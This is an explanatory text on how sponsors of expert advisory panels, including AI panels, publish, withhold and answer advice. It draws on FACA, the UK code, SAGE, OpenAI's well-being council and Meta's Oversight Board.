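| Accuracy test: 4% of 2,000 answers wrong | The supplier, which earns more if the chatbot launches | Named reader: two members read the answers at the supplier's office | They re-marked 200 answers chosen at random and found 17 wrong, or 8.5% | Moderate for the members' figure, low for the supplier's |
| Transcripts from a trial with 600 claimants | The ministry's project team | Panel: all members read copies without names | One member compared 50 copies with the originals and found only personal details missing | High for the kinds of error, low for their frequency, because the claimants were volunteers |
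| Report that a certain prompt reveals other people's records | A security firm working for the ministry | Named reader: one member saw the prompt | The member watched the prompt succeed twice before the repair and fail ten times after it | High that the flaw existed, moderate that the repair works |
| Estimate that delay would cost £3 million a month | The ministry's finance team | Closed: the ministry refused to share the calculation | None | None |

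The first entry shows why a small check is worth making. The members found 17 errors in a random sample of 200 answers, so the true error rate is probably between 5% and 13%, and the supplier's figure of 4% looks too low. The members did not need to publish the questions to show this, and if the supplier disagrees, it can ask a third party to mark the same 200 answers.

The panel cannot tell whether the estimate in the fourth entry is right, so it leaves the figure out of its reasoning and records that it asked for the calculation. The entry does not mean that the estimate is wrong, since the finance team may have done careful work that includes confidential contract prices. If the minister launches the chatbot to save £3 million a month, she will have to defend that figure without the panel's support.

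## Publishing the advice and the disagreement

A sponsor can give its panel all the evidence it asks for and still mislead the public by choosing which of the panel's reports to publish. People also draw conclusions when no report appears, so selective publication can leave them more misinformed than if there were no panel.

### What silence is worth

Suppose a panel reviews 1,000 AI systems, of which 200 are unsafe. The panel objects to 80% of the unsafe systems and 10% of the safe ones. It makes 160 justified objections and 80 mistaken ones, so a system it objects to has a two in three chance of being unsafe.

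If the sponsor publishes every objection, the public hears nothing about the other 760 systems. Only 40 of those, or about 5%, are unsafe. Before the review, the chance that a system was unsafe was 20%, so the lack of a published objection is good evidence that a system is safe.

Now suppose the sponsor withholds 90% of the objections. The public hears no objection to 976 systems, of which 184, or about 19%, are unsafe, so the lack of a published objection is almost worthless as evidence that a system is safe.

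| Share of objections published | Chance that a system is unsafe if the public hears no objection |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 90% | 7% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 10% | 19% |
| None | 20% |

The damage occurs when readers don't know about the withholding. They see 24 published objections, conclude that the sponsor is open about criticism, and estimate a 5% chance that each other system is dangerous. Without the panel, they would have correctly estimated 20%.

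The 19% figure depends on the sponsor releasing the systems anyway. A sponsor might instead repair or drop a system after a private objection, which would make the systems it does release safer. Some sponsors surely do this, but outsiders cannot tell them apart from sponsors that ignore the objection and release the system.

A sponsor with several panels can mislead people without withholding anything from the panel it quotes. Suppose 20% of systems are unsafe, and each panel has a 20% chance of clearing an unsafe system and a 90% chance of clearing a safe one. If the sponsor sends an unsafe system to three panels that work independently, there is a 49% chance that at least one clears it (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A reader who sees only one clearance will put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 5%. A reader who also sees objections from the other two panels should put it at 78%.

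Shopping among panels for helpful advice works less well when they share members, because such panels tend to make the same mistakes. A ministry can also shop for advice without intending to, by consulting an ethics panel, a security panel and a national academy and then quoting whichever was most helpful.

### When bad news comes out by itself

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that someone with no duty to publish bad news may still be unable to hide it. Their argument also applies to panels. Suppose a panel grades a system from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe), with each grade equally likely. The sponsor can publish the grade or stay silent, but cannot change it, and the public knows that the sponsor has it.

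1. A sponsor with a 5 publishes it.
2. The public infers that a silent sponsor has a grade between 1 and 4, which averages 2.5.
3. Sponsors with a 4 or a 3 don't want people to take them for a 2.5, so they publish too.
4. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, which averages 1.5, so a sponsor with a 2 also publishes.
5. Only a sponsor with a 1 has nothing to gain from publishing, and everyone reads its silence correctly.

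Real audiences are less sceptical than this. In experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, players guessed too high when their partners kept a number secret, and partners with low numbers exploited this by staying silent. Film studios may benefit from the same mistake. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found in 2012 that American films not shown to critics before release earned 10% to 30% more than comparable films, apparently because some filmgoers did not take the missing reviews as a warning.

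Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, identified a deeper problem in 1985. Even a perfectly sceptical public cannot force sponsors to disclose bad news if it doesn't know whether they have any news. Suppose there is only an even chance that the panel graded the system. If it didn't, the public's best guess at the grade is the average, 3. If sponsors with a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, the public's best estimate for any silent sponsor is about 2.6, so a sponsor with a 2 looks better by saying nothing.

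Sponsors find it harder to hide a low grade as people become surer that a grade exists. If people think the chance is 90%, their estimate of a silent sponsor's grade falls to about 1.7, and a sponsor with a 2 does better to publish. The easiest way to get unfavorable advice published may therefore be to tell people which advice to expect.

### A register of questions

The safeguard that follows from Dye's result is a public register of every question a sponsor puts to a panel, with the date the advice is due. The register stops the sponsor from pretending that there was no advice, though it doesn't force the sponsor to publish it.

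For the imaginary ministry's benefits chatbot, the register might look like this at the beginning of June:

| Question | Asked of | Asked on | Advice due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the chatbot's answers accurate enough for a launch? | Chatbot panel | 2 March | 24 April | Delivered 23 April, not published |
| Can the chatbot reveal other people's records? | Security advisers | 9 March | 10 April | Delivered 9 April, withheld until a repair, review date 1 July |
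| Can claimants who struggle with the chatbot reach a person? | Chatbot panel | 16 March | 8 May | Withdrawn by the ministry on 20 April |
| Are the chatbot's answers accurate enough for a launch? | University group | 4 May | 29 May | Published 29 May |

A journalist who saw only the university group's report would write a favourable story. With the register, she can ask why the ministry put the same question twice and published only the later answer. The ministry will have to explain, though the reason may be innocent. For example, the supplier may have improved the chatbot in between.

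The register has to include withdrawn questions and cover all of a sponsor's panels, or it will miss the most important cases. Somebody outside the project team should keep it, and each panel's chair should check the entries. A developer could reasonably object that an entry might reveal an unreleased product. The entry could use a code name until the release, as long as the dates and the panel's name are accurate. A sponsor may also respond to the register by asking fewer questions or asking them informally, which is harder to address. Triggers in the mandate help when a sponsor asks fewer questions, and a rule that members must enter any request they receive helps with informal ones.

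In medicine, a complete list of trials has exposed selective publication. In a 2008 study, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what had appeared in journals. The FDA's reviewers had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those had been published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished and 11 had been published in a way that made them look positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's reviewers had judged only 51% positive. Turner and his colleagues could work this out only because the FDA's files included the unpublished trials.

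British food safety already has something close to a register. UK Government's *Update on the work of other advisory committees* (2026), from September, describes a project on keeping food safe when extreme weather or contamination disrupts supplies. It gives late summer or early autumn as the expected date for the recommendations, so readers can notice if they don't arrive. But a list is only useful if it is current, and the March edition, the Food Standards Agency's *Update on the work of other Scientific Advisory Committees* (2026), came out on 30 June with an entry for one committee that dated from January.

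### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The United States puts many publication duties into law. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 after finding that advisory committees were multiplying and that many worked inconsistently and out of sight (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*). The act applies to groups that the president or an agency establishes or uses for advice, unless every member is a permanent federal employee. Agencies reported 1,021 such committees in the 2023 fiscal year.

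The current text, U.S. Congress' *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), contains these main duties:

- A committee must file a charter before it meets, with its objectives, its expected cost and the official it reports to.
- It must meet in public, and the government must announce each meeting in advance.
- It must let the public inspect its minutes, drafts and working papers, and the documents it received, subject to the exemptions in freedom of information law.
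- Its chair must certify that the minutes are accurate.
- Its members must be fairly balanced in their points of view, the rule that a court used in 2026 to suspend the new vaccine committee.

The head of an agency can close part of a meeting for reasons such as national security, but must explain why in writing. The committee must then issue a summary of its activities at least once a year. The Act entirely exempts a few sponsors, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve. Committees of the National Academy of Sciences follow separate rules.

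The Act is much better at preventing secrecy than at protecting independence. A committee may meet only when a designated federal official calls or approves the meeting. The official must attend, can adjourn the meeting if they judge that to be in the public interest, and approves the agenda unless the committee advises the president. So an agency that fears a committee's next report can refuse to hold a meeting, even though it could not keep one secret.

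It can also move the argument out of public view. The Act's definition of a committee includes subcommittees, but government regulations exempt those that report to a parent committee instead of directly to an official. So a subcommittee can settle the difficult questions in private and send an agreed text to the parent committee to adopt in public. According to Stuessy and Marchsteiner, the regulations also exempt groups whose members give individual advice, so an official who asks twelve experts for their separate opinions may not have to make any of them public.

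Panels that AI developers appoint fall outside the Act because the government neither establishes nor "utilizes" them. Utilizing a panel means managing or controlling it, so an official can read a company panel's report and act on it without bringing the panel under the Act. Courts have read the term narrowly even when the government was closely involved. A legal reference chapter, *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, cites a 1999 appeals court ruling about a panel that a consultant had convened under a contract with the Environmental Protection Agency. The contract required the panel and the agency could approve its members, but the court held that the agency had neither established nor utilized it.

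Extending the Act to companies would be a mistake, because a developer cannot discuss an unfixed flaw in front of its competitors. But a developer could voluntarily adopt parts of the Act. It could easily publish the panel's mandate and cost and have the chair, rather than the company, certify the minutes.

### EPIC and the AI commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the fifteen-member commission. A campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), began asking for the commission's records in February 2019 and sued that September. By then the commission had held at least thirteen meetings and received more than a hundred briefings, and according to EPIC's complaint it had published no agendas or minutes.

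In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the government argued that freedom of information law did not cover the commission because it was not an agency. Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed. Congress had described the commission by statute as an "establishment in the executive branch", which is one of the ways freedom of information law describes an agency. The same statute explicitly exempted a different commission, on cyberspace, from that law, so Congress evidently knew how to write an exemption.

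The government then used the ruling to argue that the commission, as an agency, could not also be an advisory committee and so did not have to hold open meetings. McFadden rejected this argument in June 2020 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), finding that the commission could comply with both freedom of information law and the Federal Advisory Committee Act. He compared the commission to Janus, the Roman god whose two faces look backward and forward, because freedom of information law makes an agency hand over existing documents on request, while the Act makes a committee announce its meetings and keep publishing its records without waiting for a request.

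He also rejected a claim that the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees, which would have exempted the commission from the Act. The commission was temporary, and its members met irregularly around their day jobs. If the government had won this point, an agency could have avoided the Act by briefly putting its outside experts on the payroll.

The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020 and had by then released thousands of pages, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). This was a clear victory, but it came seventeen months after EPIC's first request and nearly two years after Congress created the commission, which had already delivered two reports. EPIC also needed lawyers and had to know that the commission existed. It is still an open question whether the Act itself gives private citizens a right to sue, according to ACUS's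 *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from the federal agency that studies administrative procedure. EPIC had to seek a writ of mandamus, a court order that compels officials to carry out a clear legal duty.

The commissioners voted unanimously for their recommendations at that first public meeting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bureau Of Cyberspace Security And Emerging Technology* (2020). They may have agreed all along, but open meetings also give members a reason to resolve their differences beforehand, and the public then sees the vote without the argument.

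### The UK Code of Practice

Britain relies on guidance. The UK Government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) is not legally binding, but committees should follow it where they can, and the secretariat should record the reason if they can't. Under the code, committees should publish at least:

- their programme of work
- agendas and minutes
- their final advice, if the chair and members think it appropriate
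- an annual report

Committees should normally publish advice when they give it to the sponsor, or as soon as possible afterwards. If they don't publish it at all, they should record why. Minutes should not attribute opinions to named members. Committees that meet rarely should agree and publish their minutes within three months.

The code leaves the decision to publish with the committee, whereas American law leaves much of it with officials. Under the code, sponsors also should not make announcements on subjects related to a committee's advice without clearance from the chair and members. This helps prevent a conclusion from being quoted without its caveat, because the people most likely to notice the omission see the press release before it goes out. A minister might object that the rule lets unelected advisers hold up government announcements. Limiting clearance to sentences that describe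 the advice, and giving the chair one working day to respond, would meet most of that objection.

The code's list of publications comes close to requiring a register, but a programme of work can be vague, and the code does not require the exact questions or due dates. It also sets no penalty for a department that ignores it, and a body can fall outside it altogether. The UK Government's *Consultation on the code of practice for scientific advisory committees and councils* (2021) treats the country's best-known advisory group as neither a formal scientific advisory committee nor a body with members.

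### The pandemic group's papers

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, or SAGE, brings together different experts for each emergency. It began meeting about the new coronavirus in January 2020. By March, ministers were telling the public that they were following the science, but people outside the government had little way to check what the science was. The government released some of the group's papers that month. On 4 May it published a list of participants, leaving out two people who had withheld their names. It published the minutes of the early meetings on 29 May, more than two months after the first lockdown began.

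Officials had reasons for the delay. In earlier emergencies SAGE's papers had usually come out after the crisis ended, which works for a short emergency such as a two-week flood. Security advisers had recommended keeping the names secret, and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told Parliament that anonymity protected participants from lobbying. These are reasonable arguments for withholding names for a time, but they hardly apply to estimates of how fast a virus is spreading.

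Outside scrutiny could have helped most with those estimates. According to the minutes of 16 March 2020, British cases might have been doubling every five or six days, but later analysis put the figure nearer three. Over two weeks, cases multiply about sevenfold if they double every five days and about twenty-fivefold if they double every three. Scientists outside the meetings had no chance to correct the error, though they might not have done so in time anyway, since the data were poor and several of the best modellers already attended.

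Secrecy also encouraged David King, a former chief scientific adviser, to set up a competing group in May. The group, called Independent SAGE, met in public. It gave people another opinion, but some found it hard to tell the two groups apart.

Publication became much faster after that, but advice could still come out after the decision it concerned. On 21 September SAGE advised the government to consider a short national lockdown. The minutes appeared on 12 October, a few hours after the prime minister had announced a milder system of local restrictions. Members of Parliament and the public had debated what to do for three weeks without knowing what the experts had recommended. If a register had shown the date of the advice, an MP could have asked for the advice while the decision was still open, though the register entry would not have changed the government's decision.

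### Who should publish

The sponsor usually publishes the panel's advice, because it has the website and the press office. It can also correct errors and prepare its response. But a sponsor that controls the date can release a report just before a holiday, when few people will notice it, or hold it until the decision has passed, as happened in October 2020. A milder problem is that a sponsor that writes the summary can list the topics and leave out the recommendations, as the Government Digital Service's summary of its panel's June meeting illustrates.

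If the panel publishes its own advice, the sponsor loses control of the timing and the wording. The panel may release something dangerous by mistake, or surprise a minister who has had no time to read the advice. Giving the sponsor the text in advance, but no veto, addresses both problems. European food law goes quite far in limiting control over publication. It requires the European Food Safety Authority to publish its panels' opinions immediately after adoption, and always to include minority opinions.

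Governments can also approve a text before it comes out, as they do at the IPCC, which reviews climate science. Scientists write a full report, which can run to thousands of pages, and draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates must then reach consensus on each sentence of the summary. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, but they cannot easily keep a true sentence that a government wants to delete.

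In Berlin in April 2014, delegates reviewing the summary on reducing emissions removed figures that grouped countries by income, because the grouping could have affected who was expected to cut emissions. They also removed most of a section on international agreements. Robert Stavins, one of that section's lead authors, complained to the organisers that governments had put political convenience above scientific integrity. Others thought the process had worked, since the deleted material stayed in the full report and the governments had accepted the rest of the summary.

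Unlike the other methods, approval makes it hard for a government to call the summary biased afterwards, because it has agreed to every sentence. That is valuable for climate science, where nearly 200 governments need a common set of facts and the findings change slowly. It would suit a panel on AI models much less well, because a single sponsor would be approving criticism of its own plans. The IPCC's method is tolerable because the full report is also published, so anyone can see what the delegates cut. A sponsor that insists on approving a summary should likewise let the panel publish its full report.

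A clause that gives the sponsor notice but no veto might read:

> The Panel must send its final advice to the Sponsor and publish it ten working days later. During that time the Sponsor may propose corrections and redactions. A disagreement about a redaction delays only the passage concerned. If the Sponsor intends to decide before the ten days end, the Panel may publish its conclusions first. The Sponsor may describe the advice in public only after the Panel has published it, or in words that the chair has approved.

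Paragraph 3 is the one a sponsor will resist, and the one that would have mattered most in the autumn of 2020.

### Whether publicity makes experts guarded

Experts who know that a newspaper may quote them could stop thinking aloud. A toxicologist may hesitate to say she has changed her mind, and a professor who hopes for a grant may not want to call a minister's favourite project dangerous. Members might also say things to impress the public.

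The best evidence comes from the committee that sets American interest rates. Its members had long believed that nobody kept verbatim records of their meetings. In 1993, they learned that old transcripts existed and, under pressure from Congress, agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they thought they were speaking in private with what members said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

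Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals during the discussion. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat analysed the transcripts by computer in 2018 and found a similar loss, but they also found that newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, prepared more thoroughly and brought more data. The researchers' measure of members' influence on later debate suggested that this gain was larger than the loss.

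So the objection is partly right, but it applies less to publishing conclusions than to publishing every word. Publishing the transcripts changed how the committee's members argued, and their votes had already been public before that. Publicity could affect an expert panel more or less than it affected this committee. The panel's members don't set policy, so a stray remark won't move markets, but they have less status and shorter terms, so they may be easier to intimidate.

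Publication has another drawback that these studies cannot measure, which is that a sponsor who dislikes open advice can look for advice elsewhere. In 1995 the Canadian government dissolved a science advisory board whose findings were public and replaced it with a committee that reported in private. A publication rule that applies to only one kind of panel will tend to push sponsors towards other kinds.

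The panel should be free to keep its drafts and exploratory remarks private, but it should publish its conclusions, its reasons and the extent of any disagreement. American law also opens meetings and drafts to the public, which probably pushes some of the real argument into subcommittees.

### Recording dissent

A panel that publishes only its agreed conclusion can hide as much as a sponsor that withholds a report. If seven members think a chatbot is safe and five don't, "the panel considers the chatbot safe" is true but badly misleading. The EU's expert group softened its red lines to reach consensus, which can leave readers unaware of a disagreement that took up much of the group's work.

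A named vote gives the public the most information. Readers can see how divided the panel was and compare each member's vote with their declared interests. The FDA's advisory committees vote this way in public. They used to vote one after another, which let members follow a respected colleague. In 2007 the agency began asking them to vote at the same time and then explain their votes. An AI panel could easily vote simultaneously too, even in a closed meeting.

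Publishing panel members' names can put them at risk. In a 2021 survey by the journal *Nature*, 15% of 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about the pandemic said they had received death threats. A member who works in a small field may also fear losing future contracts with a developer. Readers also learn little about members' reasons from a vote, particularly if the question was vague. For example, two members who vote against a release may want opposite remedies.

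By default, British committees record dissent without naming the dissenters. Under the UK Government code, committees should not pursue unanimity at the expense of recording real differences. If members can't agree, the record should set out the majority and minority positions with the reasons for each, and name the people on either side only if they ask. This protects members from the public but not from the sponsor, whose officials are usually in the room and know who objected. Since the sponsor decides on reappointments, anonymity does little for a member who worries about losing a seat.

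Unattributed dissent is also easy to distort if the panel doesn't publish how many members disagreed. "Some members expressed concerns" could mean one person or nearly half the panel. A sponsor that likes the majority's advice will imply that it was one person, and a sponsor that dislikes the advice will imply that it was nearly half.

A minority report lets dissenters set out their evidence so that others can judge the argument on its merits. It is most useful when the disagreement is about a technical question, such as whether a test resembles real use. However, writing one takes time that an unpaid member may not have, and the sponsor can quote it as a credible source against the majority. The majority should therefore have a few days to respond, and both texts should be published in the same document.

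Most panels would probably do best to publish how many members took each side every time, along with each side's reasons, and to let each member choose whether to be named. Any member should be able to attach a short statement, perhaps two pages at most, without the chair's permission. The UN's scientific panel on AI would have particular reason to publish the count because its members come from rival states and companies.

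A mandate should also explicitly allow members to repeat a published dissent, because members who are unsure what they can say afterwards will usually say nothing. Under the British code, members should support the committee's position once it is settled and avoid undermining its authority. A strict reading would silence dissenters. But the code allows the settled record to contain both a majority and a minority position, so a member who repeats a published dissent in an interview is arguably supporting that record.

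## Making the sponsor answer the advice

A sponsor can publish a panel's whole report, dissent included, and never mention it again. Readers will not know whether the sponsor disagreed with the advice, forgot about it or is quietly following it. A duty to respond requires the sponsor to answer by a set date and give reasons for rejecting any of the advice. The sponsor can still override the panel, but it has to say so.

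### The steps of an answer

A full duty to respond has eight steps, most of which take the sponsor very little time:

1. The sponsor acknowledges the advice within two working days and says which decision it bears on.
2. It answers within a fixed period, and in any case before it carries out the decision.
3. It answers each recommendation separately, by accepting it, accepting a stated part of it or rejecting it. It gives a completion date for whatever it accepts.
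4. It gives reasons for each rejection.
5. It lists the evidence behind those reasons and marks anything the panel has not seen.
6. It names the official who made the decision.
7. It states what result or event would make it reconsider.
8. It lets the panel reply, and publishes the reply next to the answer.

In step 2, requiring the sponsor to answer before acting matters more than the length of the period. If the sponsor answers after a launch, it can only explain a decision that the panel might have changed.

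The reasons in step 4 should make clear whether the sponsor disputes the panel's findings or accepts them and weighs them differently. If the imaginary minister launches her benefits chatbot because she believes the panel has overestimated its errors, she should give the panel her data. If she accepts the panel's figure but thinks shorter queues are worth the errors, she should explain that trade-off to the public. Unless her answer makes clear which of these is her reason, the panel can't tell whether more evidence would make any difference.

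Step 7 holds the sponsor to its own prediction. If a minister expects the chatbot to make few errors, she should be willing to say how many errors would lead her to switch it off.

Officials have many ways of replying without answering:

| Reply | What is missing | A usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| "We welcome this valuable report" | Any decision | Accept or reject each recommendation |
| "We accept this in principle" | An action and a date | "Staff will check refusals from 1 June" |
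| "We will keep this under review" | A condition for acting | "We will act if more than 5% of answers are wrong" |
| "We already do this" | Proof | The existing rule and the date it took effect |

Company lawyers will probably object most to steps 4 and 6, because if a user is harmed, a signed record that the company read a warning and rejected it could become evidence in a lawsuit. The objection is serious, but the warning exists whether or not the company answers it, and a sensible written reason may help the company's defence. The greater danger is that the company will stop asking for written advice, which is another reason for fixed triggers in the mandate.

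A panel can also abuse the sponsor's duty to answer. If it sends forty recommendations, the sponsor's staff will spend a month writing replies, most of them about trivia. The mandate could require full answers to the ten recommendations the panel ranks highest and one line on each of the others.

### The British principles

The British government's Principles of Scientific Advice to Government, issued after the Nutt dismissal, contain a mild version of this duty. Ministers should publicly explain the reasons for their decisions, "particularly when the decision is not consistent with scientific advice", and should represent the evidence accurately. They should not reject advice before it is published. A minister inclined not to accept a committee's advice should normally meet its chair before making a final decision, especially on matters of significant public interest.

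The meeting is the most useful part because it happens while the minister can still change her mind. The chair can also use it to correct a misreading of the report in private. But the principles set no deadline and do not require an answer to each recommendation. They are guidance, not law, although ministers should have regard to them under the Ministerial Code.

The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, Nutt's old committee, advised in March 2023 against banning nitrous oxide under the main drugs law. Three weeks later the government announced a ban anyway, largely because of antisocial behaviour. People knew what the experts had advised and why ministers had rejected it.

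The principles cover independent advice to the government. They place no duty on a company that appoints its own panel.

### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI introduced a council of outside advisers on mental health in October 2025. Within three months, it told the members it was going ahead with adult mode, a feature they had warned against. Adult mode would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

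OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's job as advising, posing questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but not written answers. It said it would "remain responsible for the decisions we make".

OpenAI's welfare council started with eight experts, none of them a specialist in suicide prevention, according to ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025). This gap was odd because a family had already sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide. By June 2026, the company's page listed six members.

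Altman announced the erotic feature on X only hours after OpenAI introduced the council, and without warning his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Fortune (2025) reported that in August he had said he was proud that the company resisted temptations such as a "sex bot avatar", which might increase growth but conflict with its long-term goal. OpenAI had therefore publicly committed itself on one of the most sensitive questions in the council's field almost as soon as the council existed.

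*OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times, reports that council members expressed strong reservations and that OpenAI told them it was going ahead regardless. When they met the company's representatives in January 2026, they were "unanimous—and furious". They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to gain access. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

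The Journal's account of the meeting, which relies on unnamed people, describes a unanimous objection, not a vote. The Decoder later wrote that the council had "reportedly voted unanimously" against the feature, though further down the same article says only that members "unanimously pushed back". The difference matters because a vote is taken on a specific proposal. Members who all object to a plan may want the company to drop it, postpone it or fix the age check first, and the reports do not show which of these the council wanted.

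### The age check and OpenAI's replies

OpenAI planned to keep minors out with software that estimates a user's age from behaviour. At one point the software mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to the Journal's sources. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have let in up to 12 million of them. The company may have improved the software since.

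The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives an error rate of about 10%, but describes it as the share of all users whom the system could misclassify. This is a different measure because it also counts adults mistaken for minors. Those adults only lose access to a feature, so a useful answer to the council would have reported their rate separately from the rate of minors mistaken for adults.

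OpenAI replied to the Journal through a spokeswoman. Set against the council's objections, its replies look like this:

| Objection | OpenAI's reply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Users may become emotionally dependent | It trains its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and to remind users that they need real-world ones | How well this works in erotic conversations |
| Minors may get in | Its age prediction performs about as well as the rest of the industry's and will never be foolproof | The error rate it would accept |
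| Vulnerable users may come to serious harm | It has hired mental health experts and has a plan to monitor long-term effects | What finding would make it withdraw the feature |

None of the replies contains a number or a condition that the council could have tested, though they are otherwise reasonable and no age check is perfect. The spokeswoman also stressed that the feature would be limited to text, which she described as smut rather than pornography.

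Outsiders still had little to test months later. 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения* reports that child-safety experts complained in August 2026 that OpenAI had not published error rates for its age prediction. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, later tested accounts registered to adults. Clubic's *ChatGPT pour les ados* reports that these accounts did not switch to the teenage version over several days, even after testers told ChatGPT the user's real age. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play. OpenAI says the tests do not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice.

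### Whether the advice caused the delay

Adult mode had already missed its planned December launch before the January meeting. In early March OpenAI postponed it again to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users right now", a spokesperson said, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. The company also said that getting the experience right would take more time, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. It still intended to release the feature.

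Later that month OpenAI shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web reported that the company first wanted to study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments. This reason is the best evidence that the council had some influence, because emotional dependence was one of its two main warnings.

But OpenAI had other reasons to stop. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some investors thought the product would earn too little to justify the damage to the company's reputation. At least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The Next Web suggests that the investors' concerns may have been decisive. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report, mentions objections from staff and investors but none from the council. Engadget's *OpenAI drops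 plans to release an adult chatbot* adds that the company had been debating whether to release the feature at all.

OpenAI heard the council's objection in January but kept to its plan for about two more months. The advice probably contributed to the eventual decision to shelve the feature, but the timing also suggests that it was not enough alone. It may have worked mainly through a leak to the press rather than through the formal channel, since the company shelved the feature soon after the Journal published the council's warnings.

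Meanwhile, OpenAI was publicly citing the council on points where the two agreed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026) described working closely with the council's experts on a feature that lets adults designate a trusted contact. The credit may be deserved, but the post, published about a month after the meeting, gave readers no reason to suspect a serious disagreement.

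ChatGPT's adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, and its restrictions on erotic content remained in force, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). If OpenAI revives the plan, it could publish the council's advice and the company's answer before the launch. If OpenAI had published a dated answer in January, outsiders would now have a much better idea of what the advice changed.

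### The drug agency's record

The Food and Drug Administration has responded to its expert panels' votes for decades. US law gives the official responsible for a drug 90 days to review an advisory panel's recommendations. The official must then tell the affected parties the decision, or explain why there isn't one yet, and must document the reasons. The law doesn't require a reply to the panel itself.

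A 2023 paper in *JAMA Health Forum* by C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues examined how often the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed the advice of its human drug committees, using 409 meetings held between 2010 and 2021. The FDA's action matched the committee's vote in 262 of 298 cases, or 88%. It approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported but turned down only 67% of those they opposed. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which it approved in 2021, is the best-known example of an approval against a committee's advice.

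A 2019 study in *The Milbank Quarterly* by Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross found that the agency departed from its committees' advice 22% of the time between 2008 and 2015. In about three-quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than the committee.

The two studies differ on whether the agency leans towards approval or caution when it disagrees, probably in large part because they cover different years and different kinds of decision. An approval after a negative vote is also not always an override, because the company may have returned with better data. Anyone who quotes a single rate for the agency should at least say which decisions it covers.

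Neither rate measures how much the committees influenced the agency. Its staff read the same trial results as the committee members, so they would often have reached the same conclusion without a meeting. The agency also decides when to consult the committees, so it could follow their advice every time by asking only about easy cases. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then its chief drug regulator, said he wanted to move away from panels that vote on individual drugs.

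### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created its Oversight Board to review how it moderates content. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company. Meta can reject the board's policy recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly, normally within 60 days. For each one, it says whether it will implement it fully or in part, study its feasibility, or take no further action, or whether it already does what the board asks.

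By the end of 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta had implemented or was making progress on about three-quarters of them.

The board checks these answers itself, which is the most useful part of the arrangement for other panels to copy. It separates changes that published information confirms from those that Meta only reports. It also has a category for recommendations that Meta has reframed by agreeing to something other than what the board asked for. That category would be useful to a panel whose sponsor tends to accept recommendations "in principle".

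In 2022, Meta's Oversight Board made 32 recommendations about cross-check, a programme that gave celebrities, politicians and other prominent users an extra review before Meta removed their posts. Meta agreed to implement 11 fully and 15 in part, said it would keep assessing one, and rejected five. Its acceptance rate was 34%, or 81% if partial acceptances count. One of the rejected recommendations was to label some of the accounts that benefited, which would have let the public see whom the programme favoured. Meta said that labels could make those users targets for bad actors. That concern is legitimate, and readers can weigh it because Meta had to explain its decision.

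Figures on how often a sponsor answers or follows advice leave out the questions it never asks. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful content without first asking its Oversight Board for an opinion on the changes. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing them hastily.

### The West Midlands police committee

In 2019, West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, and the local police and crime commissioner set up a data ethics committee to advise on the force's data projects. The committee publishes its minutes, the papers it receives and its advice, so outsiders can follow a project from one meeting to the next.

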